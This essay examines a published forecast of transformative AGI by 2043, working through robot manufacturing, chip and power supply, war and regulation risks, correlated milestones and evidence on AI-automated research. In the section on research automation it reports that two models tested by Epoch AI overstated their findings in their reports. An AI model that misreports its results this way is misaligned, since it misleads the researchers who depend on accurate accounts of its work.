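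In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. They calculate that production would reach 75 million humanoids a year in 2031 if the trend continued, but they don't trust this extrapolation, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing.

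Market researchers expect slower growth. IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000. If production grew tenfold from 2026 to 2030 and then kept growing at that rate, it would reach 40 million in about 2038, though few industries keep growing that fast once they are large. But such forecasts have recently been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China twice, from 14,000 to 50,000, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

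A trend based on today's demand could also be a poor guide to a world with AGI, in which almost every employer would want robots. Denain and Rivière therefore ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They compare this with American industry in the Second World War. Fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the war and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, but even with enormous government funding the industry took four years to build. Similar accelerations in robotics would bring production to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

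They get lower figures when they consider what factories need. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Robot and car factories produce about the same number of machines per square foot, so making 10 million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, and making 40 million would require about 80.

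A shortage of parts could limit robot production more than a shortage of factory buildings. Each major joint needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Even if robot makers bought the world's whole current supply of reducers, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with highly dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers. Producers could expand, since making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms needed to make chips. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

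They consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Even the plausible range is only an eighth to a quarter of the paper's 40 million, though it comes just three years after demand starts to surge.

If robot production reached 5–10 million a year three years into a surge and then doubled annually, it would pass 40 million a year after another two or three years. Factories would have built the necessary 100 million hard-working robots six to seven years after the surge began, so it would have to begin by about 2036 to meet the 2043 deadline. That leaves plenty of time if AGI arrives in 2030, but if it arrives in 2040, the robots will probably come too late. The paper's comparison with Tesla is more discouraging, since the company took 13 years to go from launching its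 first car to making a million a year. But Tesla had to persuade drivers to give up cars that already worked well, whereas a robot that replaced a worker for a few dollars an hour would have buyers immediately.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and do the factory work. Binder instead considers what happens when robots build more robots. An economy that makes its own workers can reinvest much more of its output, because new factories don't sit idle for lack of staff. Binder uses American input-output tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change this, because they are a small share of total output.

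The first years would be slower, because today's economy has few of the machines needed to make robots. Binder expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of AGI, which is compatible with the paper's 40 million. The paper's calculation is good evidence that scarce materials would not prevent mass production. But it assumes that AI-controlled machines can do all the work of mining, construction and manufacturing, so it is no evidence that the robots would be capable enough.

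The 60% estimate now looks low if capable AI arrives by the early 2030s, because prices have already fallen far below the paper's example and factories would have about a decade to expand. It looks too high if capable AI arrives around 2040. A forecaster could estimate these cases separately.

### How to tell whether robots are good enough

A robot's purchase price is easy to check but not very informative by itself. A useful test would be to send robots to workplaces that the manufacturer had not chosen or prepared for, and give them a broad sample of manual jobs. The testers would record how many jobs the robots finished to a normal professional standard, how long they took, and how much help people gave them.

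If a robot's body costs $1.50 an hour, its computing costs $2.50 an hour, and it works at half a person's speed, one human-equivalent hour of work costs $8. A remote operator who earns $15 an hour and helps for a tenth of the robot's working time adds $3. If the robot succeeds at 80% of its tasks and each failure wastes the whole cost, an hour of finished work costs $13.75. If the operator had to control the robot all the time, that hour would cost $47.50, and the employer would gain nothing by buying the robot.

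The total amount of work matters as well as its cost. If all 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 worked 8,000 hours a year at a person's speed, they would do about 300 million hours of work, or about 0.04% of the paper's 800 billion hours. Counting hours of useful work would also include work by robots with wheels or fixed arms, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect to be enough for many jobs and easier to manufacture.

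Working lifetime takes the longest to measure. A robot that starts work at the beginning of 2041 could not have completed 20,000 hours by January 2043, even if it never stopped. Judges would have to estimate its lifetime from older models, or from how quickly its joints and hands were wearing out.

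## Whether chips, electricity and world events would allow it

Software and robots that can do a person's work still need huge numbers of computers to run on. If factories could make only enough chips for a million AI workers, people would still do almost all of the world's work, however little each AI cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 46% chance that chip and electricity production will expand enough by 2043, and about a 38% chance that none of the five derailments, such as a war over Taiwan, will delay transformative AI past that year.

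### Seven levels of need

They measure the need for chips in wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. One wafer holds about 50 large AI chips. They assume that by 2038 a chip will do 100 times as much computing as Nvidia's H100 for the same money and electricity. With such chips, running AI that did 10% of the world's work would take 300,000 to 30 million wafers, and training it would take 20,000 to 1 billion.

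The range is too wide for a single forecast, so they split it into seven levels and treat them as equally likely. They assume chips last five years, so a need for 10 million wafers means making 2 million a year. Each level also needs a corresponding amount of electricity, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large power station.

| Wafers needed | Wafers a year | Growth needed over 15 years | Power needed | Chance of enough wafers | Chance of enough power | Chance of both |
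|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 20,000 | None | Under 1 GW | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | None | 1 GW | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 17% a year | 10 GW | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 36% a year | 100 GW | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 58% a year | 1,000 GW | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 85% a year | 10,000 GW | 5% | 5% | Under 1% |
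| Over 1 billion | Over 200 million | Over 85% a year | Over 10,000 GW | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The last column is the chance of enough wafers multiplied by the chance of enough power, and its seven figures average 46%. Wafers and power share a row because an AI that needs many chips will generally need a lot of electricity too.

The result depends mostly on how much computing AGI would need. The levels up to 1 million wafers contribute 40 of the 46 percentage points, and the levels of 100 million or more contribute less than one. The probability for this step would be 86% if AGI were known to need 1 million wafers and 3% if it were known to need 100 million.

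The high levels get such low chances because chip factories take three to five years to build. The factories also need printing machines that cost about $200 million each, and ASML, the only company that makes them, had built about 150 by late 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point to the chip shortage that began in 2020. Carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 because they couldn't get enough fairly simple chips, and even with that much money at stake, chipmakers couldn't catch up within three years.

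The highest levels would also make AI too expensive. A hundred million wafers hold five billion chips. Running them for a year at $2.50 an hour each, the price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use for an H100, would cost about $110 trillion. The AIs would do a trillion hours of work, so each hour of work would cost about $110, far above the $25 limit.

The chain assumes that AI has already met that limit, so these levels shouldn't appear in the table. They appear because most of their chips are for training, and the 16% for the cost step covers only inference. A forecaster could move the cost of training into the cost step, which would lower the 16% and raise the 46% to 79%, the average of the four lowest levels. The forecast for the whole chain would hardly change, but the 79% would be a better estimate of the chance that factories and power stations can keep up with an AI that people can afford.

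### Chip production since 2023

Nvidia was using about 20,000 wafers a year for its data-centre chips in early 2023, by the paper's rough estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, Nvidia used 7.4% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. World production was about 3.8 million, so Nvidia used about 280,000, or 14 times the earlier figure. That is more than the 200,000 a year that the million-wafer level requires.

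Production now has less far to grow to reach the higher levels by 2038:

| Wafers needed | Growth needed from 2023 | Growth needed from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 36% a year | 16% a year |
| 100 million | 58% a year | 39% a year |
| 1 billion | 85% a year | 66% a year |

Each required growth rate has fallen to about what the level below it required in 2023. If a given growth rate is as likely to be achieved as before, the chance of enough wafers rises from 50% to 90% for the 10-million level and from 10% to 50% for the 100-million level. With those changes, and near-certainty for the million-wafer level, the probability of the whole step rises from 46% to about 53%. Raising the chances for power in the same way brings it to about 60%.

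That may be too optimistic about the 100-million level, which requires 20 million wafers a year, more than five times the world's advanced production in 2025. Recent growth has been fast enough, though. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, expects demand for AI wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. That is about 82% a year, but AI chips could grow that quickly partly because they started as a small share of the industry.

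In 2025, the main limits on AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of advanced wafers. In theory, chipmakers could expand AI production about eightfold by taking wafers from phones and laptops, but they can't get more high-bandwidth memory the same way because AI already uses nearly all of it.

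Suppliers are expanding packaging capacity quickly. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later, and it has since raised its target to 125,000, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). Memory became scarcer over the same period, and by the last quarter of 2025 the four designers were using 97% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory. A table that counts only processor wafers and electricity could therefore be too optimistic.

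### Counting computing power directly

Wafers are an awkward unit because the chips on them keep improving, so a forecaster can instead compare the total computing power of the world's AI chips with what an AI workforce would need. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), those chips total 2 × 10²² FLOPS. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that doing 10% of the world's work would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPS if each AI needs 10¹⁶, and 3 × 10²⁶ if each needs 10¹⁸.

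Epoch AI estimates that the computing power companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The table shows when the total would be large enough at the 2.5-fold rate and at two slower ones.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | Enough if each AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOPS | Enough if each AI needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2031 | 2036 |
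| 2-fold | 2033 | 2039 |
| 1.5-fold | 2038 | 2049 |

These dates are somewhat early because they assume that every chip runs the AI workforce, with none used for training or for today's uses. Still, if AGI needs little computing, growth could slow a lot without delaying it past the deadline. If AGI needs a hundred times as much, whether it arrives in time depends on the growth rate.

### Electricity and money

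All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW at full power, including cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI. That is about the peak demand of New York State. The world has passed the 10 GW level in the paper's table and is about a third of the way to 100 GW.

Actual use is lower, because chips don't all run at full power. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 20 GW, up from 95 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Gartner also warns that a power shortage now limits how much AI capacity companies can add.

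Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't rule out the 1,000 GW level, though it is twice what the United States generates. When they wrote, the world was installing enough solar panels each year to supply about 30 GW on average, and annual installations were growing by more than 20% a year. If that growth continued, by 2043 a single year's new panels could supply more than 1,000 GW. But cars, heating and industry will also need much more electricity as they stop burning fuel.

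Training may need a lot of power in one place, which is harder to arrange than power for running trained AIs, since companies can spread those over many smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with computers that can draw about 1 GW. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, a 10 GW site would be running by the second half of 2029.

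Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that anyone would pay for 100 GW of power stations, which they thought could easily cost $1 trillion, "far beyond any private investment ever made". By April 2026 the largest cloud companies were committing roughly $650 billion to AI, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026).

Nvidia's sales have also grown much faster than the 50% a year in the paper. Its data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or $430 billion at an annual rate, up from about $16 billion in early 2023. At 50% a year, sales would not have reached that level until 2031. The company is preparing for more growth and has raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing.

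Sales can't keep growing by 50% a year until 2043. Another 16 years at that rate would take Nvidia's data-centre sales to about $280 trillion a year, more than the perhaps $200 trillion that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the whole world to produce in 2042. Buyers may run short of cash much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest buyers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, so further growth depends on whether AI earns enough to persuade investors.

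The expansion since 2023 is a good reason to raise the 46%, but even 60% would bring the whole chain to only about 0.5%.

### Five ways to lose time

The remaining steps are the five derailments. A once-a-century event has an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, and the chance that at least one of five such independent events happens in that time is about 63%.

| Disruption | How they estimated the risk | Chance of avoiding a delay past 2043 |
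|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A judgement that governments would probably not stop AGI, despite the threat to jobs and security | 70% |
| AI-caused delay | A judgement that early AGIs would probably not obstruct or discourage further progress | 90% |
| War | 40% chance of a severe war, and 75% chance that it causes the delay | 70% |
| Pandemics | 5% chance of the delay from a natural pandemic, and 5% from an engineered one | 90% |
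| Depression | 10% chance of a depression, and 50% chance that it causes the delay | 95% |

The figures for regulation and AI-caused delay are guesses, though societies have held back other technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power. The other figures start from past events or published forecasts. For example, the United States has had one depression in about 200 years that clearly slowed invention. Patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not recover until the 1960s.

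Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied mainly on forecasts about Taiwan to estimate the risk from war. In July 2021 six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. At the same yearly rate, the chance over 15 years is 36%. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a 40% chance in May 2023 that China would invade by 2035. A war there would matter because TSMC made all the advanced AI chips. Its chairman had said an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate, since they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

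Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, perhaps 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raised the total to 40% because countries losing a race to AGI might attack the leader. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these wars is already 37%, so the increase they call substantial is only three percentage points. Readers who agree that AGI would make war much more likely should therefore go above 40%, and those who disagree should go only slightly below it.

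### A delay matters only near the deadline

Christiano saw war as a reason to expect AGI later, but he didn't understand what event the 70% described. As far as he could tell, it was the chance of AGI by 2043 after considering war, divided by the chance before considering it. He also thought disruptions tend to raise very small probabilities because they make the future less predictable.

For Sanders, the 70% was the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043. The two accounts are compatible, because a chain can use Christiano's ratio as one of its factors. But the ratio depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Suppose one forecaster expects transformative AGI around 2032 and considers every year from 2028 to 2036 equally likely, while another expects it around 2041 and considers every year from 2037 to 2045 equally likely. Both see a 40% chance of a disruption that would delay it by five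 years.

| | Expected around 2032 | Expected around 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible years of arrival | 2028–2036 | 2037–2045 |
| Chance of arrival before 2043 without the disruption | 100% | 67% |
| Chance after a five-year delay | 100% | 11% |
| Overall chance, with a 40% risk of disruption | 100% | 44% |
| Factor to use in a chain | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Two forecasters can expect the same risk of war and the same damage from it, yet need different probabilities for the disruption step. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2041 should use 67%, close to the paper's 70% for war. If the other expects it in 2032, the figure should be 100%, because even an arrival in 2036 would be delayed only to 2041.

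Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this. They expect that transformative AI, if it arrives before 2043, will arrive late in the period. In a note, they say readers who expect it within 5 or 10 years "may want to substantially reduce" the forecasts of derailment, but they don't give replacement figures. Setting the war, pandemic and depression steps to 100% would raise the product of the five steps from 38% to 63%, and the probability of the whole chain to about 0.7%.

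Expecting AGI soon is a reason to lower the estimated risk from war more than the estimated risk from regulation, because a ban could cause a longer delay. After a war, people would want to rebuild the chip factories quickly, so five years is a reasonable guess for the delay. A ban lasts as long as governments enforce it, and a 15-year ban would delay an arrival from 2032 to 2047.

### War and regulation in 2026

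The five years covered by the superforecasters' forecast ended in July 2026 without a war over Taiwan. This is little evidence against the forecast, which gave a war only a 14% chance. At the same yearly rate, the chance of a war in the 16 years left before 2043 is about 38%, compared with about 45% for the whole period since the paper appeared. The world also still depends as much on Taiwan for advanced chips. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) noted in April that TSMC's factories there make nearly all of the most advanced ones.

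The war in Iran tested how well the chip industry copes with a smaller conflict. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and blocked exports from a region that supplies a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. Epoch AI still expected chip production to continue, because TSMC had spent less than 3% of its 2024 revenue on energy and could pay far more for electricity and outbid other buyers of helium.

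So far, the evidence seems to support Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view that most wars would not delay AGI by much. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was 110% higher than a year before. We can infer little from this about a war in Taiwan, which would stop chip factories rather than make their supplies more expensive.

Governments have put some obstacles in AI's way, but none has slowed it much worldwide. Virginia now makes very large electricity customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve (Quartz, 2026). A think tank warned in July that data-centre growth could lead countries such as the United States to enact new barriers (Storrow, 2026). American export controls left Nvidia with more than 600,000 chips it could not sell to China in 2025, and the company's latest sales forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing there.

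These measures make AI more expensive in some places and move it elsewhere. They are weak evidence about the 30% risk from regulation, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined how governments would act once AGI existed and was becoming cheap enough to replace most workers.

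## Whether the milestones would arrive together

The risk of regulation depends on how close AI is to replacing workers, and the technical milestones also depend on one another. A forecaster who ignores these links can get the combined probability badly wrong, even if each individual probability looks reasonable.

### Five steps and a common cause

Suppose transformative AGI needs five things, and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, all five happen in one world out of 32, or about 3%. Now add a common cause, a single factor that makes several milestones more likely, or less likely, together. It could be a research breakthrough that has an even chance of happening. Each milestone has a 90% chance with the breakthrough and a 10% chance without it. That is still 50% overall, but the chance of all five is now:

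½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

Someone who judged the milestones one at a time and multiplied would get an answer more than nine times too low. The chain rule still works, as long as the forecaster takes each success as evidence that the breakthrough has happened:

| Milestone | Chance of the breakthrough, given the earlier successes | Chance of this milestone | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
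| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90% | 29.5% |

The largest change comes right after the first success. A cautious forecaster might raise the later probabilities from 50% to 60% and think this accounted for the common cause, but the product would still be only 6.5%.

A weaker common cause has much less effect. If the breakthrough raised the probability of each milestone only to 70%, and its absence lowered it only to 30%, all five would happen 8.5% of the time. With 60% and 40%, all five would happen 4.4% of the time. So the size of the correction depends on how strongly the milestones are correlated.

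The probability that several events all happen can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore advise readers who think some steps would succeed or fail together to keep the least likely step in the group and set the others to 100%. Doing this with all five software and hardware steps leaves only the 16% for inference cost, which the five derailments reduce to 6%. To get well above 6%, a reader would have to disagree with the estimates themselves, such as how much computing AGI needs.

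### Chips and electricity

The step for chips and power contains a worked example of dependence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 51% chance of enough chip wafers and a 57% chance of enough electricity. The chance of both depends on how the two are linked:

| Assumption | Chance of enough of both | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power are independent | 29% | 0.25% |
| The needs for chips and power rise together | 46% | 0.40% |
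| Success in meeting the needs is linked as well | 51% | 0.44% |

The 29% comes from multiplying 51% by 57%, which includes some very odd scenarios, such as one where AI needs a billion wafers of chips but hardly any electricity to run them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this by pairing each level of wafer demand with a level of power demand, although they acknowledge that chips' computing power and energy efficiency could improve at different rates.

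Within each level, though, they go back to multiplying probabilities. If AI needs 10 million wafers and 100 gigawatts, they give a 50% chance of enough wafers and a 67% chance of enough power, so 34% for both. This assumes that having enough wafers doesn't make having enough power any more likely. But the same investors would be paying for both, and they would have little reason to buy chips they couldn't switch on. If there were always enough power whenever there were enough wafers at this level, the chance of both would be 50%. Making the same change at every level gives 51%.

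Linking the needs adds 17 percentage points, and linking the successes adds only five more. Success is nearly certain at the low levels and nearly impossible at the high levels, so linking the successes can change little.

### Whether the paper's figures allow for dependence

In the online discussion, one reader objected that forecasters can multiply probabilities only if they are independent, and gave inference cost and chip production as two strongly correlated steps. The rule is too strict, but the example is good. Sanders agreed with the example, describing AI progress, inference costs and the necessary scale of manufacturing as "massively correlated", and replied that the 46% for chips and power already allowed for this.

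In the paper's calculation behind the 16%, every successful case has an inference cost of $2.50 an hour or less. If the step succeeds, there is a 63% chance that the cost is $2.50, a 31% chance that it is 25 cents, and a 6% chance that it is lower still. A low cost also means that AI needs fewer chips. By the paper's estimates, doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 3 million wafers at $2.50 an hour and about 300,000 at 25 cents, assuming that chips improve as much per wafer as they do per dollar.

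Interpolating between the rows of the paper's table gives about a 61% chance of enough chips and power if 3 million wafers are needed, and about 92% if 300,000 are. The weighted average over all the successful cases is about 73%, well above 46%.

Some of the difference comes from training, which could take far more wafers than inference. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assumed cheap AI when they worked out how many wafers inference would need. But they then weighted all seven levels of need equally, as if success at the cost step gave no information about which levels were more likely.

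The 16% has a similar weakness. It comes from weighting ten levels of computing need equally, even though the estimate is conditional on people already having algorithms that can learn with realistic amounts of computing. An AI that needed 10²³ FLOPS would cost about $22 billion a year to run, even on chips 100 times better than the H100, and training it would take far more computing than running it for a year. Having working algorithms is therefore strong evidence against the three highest levels. Spreading their share over the other seven raises the 16% to 22%.

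The same calculation treats computing need and hardware progress as independent, but this assumption matters less. The result would be 20% if the best chips always came with the most efficient algorithms, and 8% if they came with the least efficient ones, perhaps because people work hardest on hardware when software falls short.

In their summary, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to speed up progress in robotics. But they justify their 60% for robots by citing the past twenty years of progress and Tesla's estimates of price and production, and they don't calculate how much AGI would add.

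Part of the forecast is itself a product of three probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 20% chance that someone invents a better device than the transistor by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is then more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers can then scale it up in time. The product is 0.3%. A device that much better would attract enormous investment, so 30% may be too low, but doubling it gives only 0.6%. If AI researchers raised the three figures to 50%, 20% and 60%, each increase would be at most fourfold, but the product would rise twentyfold to 6%.

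Sanders was right that the paper's figures allow for some dependence between milestones. Correcting the omissions that can be fixed from the paper's own numbers raises the cost step to 22% and the chips step to 73%, which brings the whole chain from 0.4% to 0.9%. A much higher forecast would require a common cause stronger than any that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer considered likely.

### When progress makes trouble more likely

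Dependence can also make the true figure lower than the product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask readers to imagine how Russia would react if the United States invented AGI. Russia's exports, economy and military strength might soon count for little, and its leaders might have little time to respond. An attack on the companies building AGI, with missiles, hackers or sanctions, could then delay it by years.

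Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and the technical milestones have a 60% chance of being met if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Fast progress also alarms governments, so the chance of avoiding a derailment is 40% in the fast case and 80% in the slow one. The chance of meeting the milestones and avoiding a derailment is then 24% in the fast case and 8% in the slow one, which averages to 16%. Multiplying the average chances, 35% and 60%, would wrongly give 21%.

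Faster progress has already led to calls for delay. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its own research. At the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the dangers of this acceleration, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). One scientist's appeal is far from a law that delays AI by a decade, but he works for a company that would lose business if it slowed down and the rest of the world did not.

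The derailments may also be linked to one another. The paper's 38% chance of avoiding all five is correct if they are independent. If every world with a less likely derailment also had the more likely ones, the chance would be 70%. If no two ever happened in the same world, it would be 15%. Some overlap seems likely, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list a depression among the possible effects of a severe pandemic. But strict regulation might make war less likely, since an international agreement to slow AI down would give countries that were behind less reason to attack the leader. Across the full range, from 15% to 70%, the probability of the whole chain would be between about 0.2% and 0.7%.

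### AI that does AI research

AI that improves AI is the most important common cause in this debate. An AI that was good at research could find the missing algorithms, invent faster training methods, reduce the computation AGI needs, and help design chips and robots. Developing such an AI would therefore make nearly every other technical step more likely.

Sanders suggested to Christiano that they disagreed most about how quickly AI would improve itself. The world might look as the paper describes if AI did so slowly, but the paper's conditional probabilities would seem "too low and too independent" if it did so quickly. Christiano agreed, and added that automating research would bring AGI so much closer that it was among the most important considerations in any forecast.

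Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will speed itself up this much, mainly because earlier technologies did not. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal they ran on, but British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. Electricity made it cheaper to manufacture electrical equipment, but prices and quantities changed gradually over decades. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and only later redesigned their factories around the motors. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about the same rate as before.

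Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that in each case there was positive feedback, but it was "subcritical". Suppose a 10% improvement in a technology leads to another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 20%. If each improvement instead led to another at least as large, growth would continue until something else limited it. Forecasters disagree about which of these patterns describes AI.

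The steam engine is a weak comparison because it could pump water out of a mine but had no part in inventing a better steam engine. It didn't increase the number of inventors, as AI that does research would. Chip-design software is a much closer parallel because it does some of the inventing. But a steady trend doesn't show that the software made no difference. Nobody could lay out the billions of transistors in a modern chip by hand, so the trend might have ended long ago without the software.

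Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that a shortage of clever people does not hold research back. Many millions are alive today, but only a tiny fraction work on AI or semiconductors, because nobody is willing to pay for more. An AGI that cost as much as a clever person would therefore change little. They concede that a superhuman AGI, or one cheaper than people, could "wildly accelerate" research, but say transformative AGI would already have arrived by then.

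That last point doesn't follow from their definition. An AI that did excellent research for $5 an hour, but had no robots and too few chips to replace most workers, would not be transformative AGI, but it would have passed some of the steps in the chain and could speed up the rest. A common cause would matter most in this situation, which their argument doesn't address.

They have better reasons to expect delays after such an AI exists. Companies need time to learn what a new technology is good for, how closely to supervise it and whom to hire. The business case for video calls was about the same in 2019 as in 2023, but it took a pandemic for companies to adopt them widely. An AI that excels at everything on a computer might also fail at half of all jobs, in which case it would not meet the milestone.

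Christiano thought that what matters is how much AI adds in total, and that it was a mistake to concentrate on the jobs it can't do. He argued that if AIs looked at people the same way, they would find many tasks that people can't do, and might wrongly conclude that human economies hardly grow. His argument is persuasive for research, where AI that does most of the work lets people concentrate on the rest. It is less relevant to the contest's definition, which requires AI to do nearly everything. Christiano accepted that he was partly objecting to the question Open Philanthropy had asked.

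### How much research AI could do in 2026

By 2026, AI was speeding up research a good deal, mostly by programming. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that AI had become good enough to automate "a major component of AI R&D". Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. That is about as high as any model can score, because tests like this contain some errors.

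OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of task, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. People tend to give an agent work they think it can do, so its success rate on all research tasks of that length is probably lower. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. A task of a few hours is also only a small piece of a project, and someone still has to decide what to try and recognise when a result is wrong.

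*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whole projects, in which Epoch AI asked models to discover a training technique that improved results as much as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the paper's technique and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they didn't fully solve the problem and they already knew about the technique.

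This is good evidence that AI could not reliably replace a research team in the autumn of 2026. But one technique is a very small sample, and the standard was hard. Epoch AI chose a technique that had worked well enough to publish, while most ideas that human researchers try never get that far. If ten human teams had received the same problem and budget, some would probably have fallen short too.

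In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most tests miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to check. In real research, deciding what counts as a good answer is a large part of the work.

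These failures are compatible with the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic. A team can work much faster when AI does its programming, even if that AI could not run a project alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The common cause, AI speeding up software research, already exists, but its strength is uncertain. If AI sped up this research by a factor of 1.7, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and the speed-up never grew, the 16 years left before 2043 would bring about 27 years' worth of progress at the old pace. That would make the software steps much more likely, but not all of them nearly certain. A speed-up that kept growing could make them all nearly certain within a few years. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI ask how much faster AI would progress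 if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on it. They conclude that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the debate.

### What faster research would do for factories

None of these tests involved building anything physical. OpenAI's agents were best at supervising computers and could probably help with the parts of chip and robot design that engineers can check in a simulation. Inventing a more efficient chip or a longer-lasting robot hand is closer to what Epoch AI tested, where the models achieved little. The two rejected projects are a warning for physical engineering too, where a poor judgement might go unnoticed until someone has built the machine and run it for months.

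Even excellent research can speed up only part of a construction project. Suppose a chip factory takes four years, one for planning and design and three for building and installing machines. If AI does the planning and design ten times as fast, the factory still takes 3.1 years. To shorten that much further, AI would have to speed up the building too, which probably means using robots, and those also have to be made in factories.

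New chip technology takes even longer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at six major improvements to transistors, and compared the year of the first prototype with the year of mass production:

| Improvement | Years from prototype to mass production |
|---|---|
| Strained silicon | about 12 |
| Immersion lithography | about 18 |
| Tri-gate transistors | about 24 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | about 25 |
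| Gate-all-around transistors | about 34 |
| Hafnium oxide insulation | about 40 |

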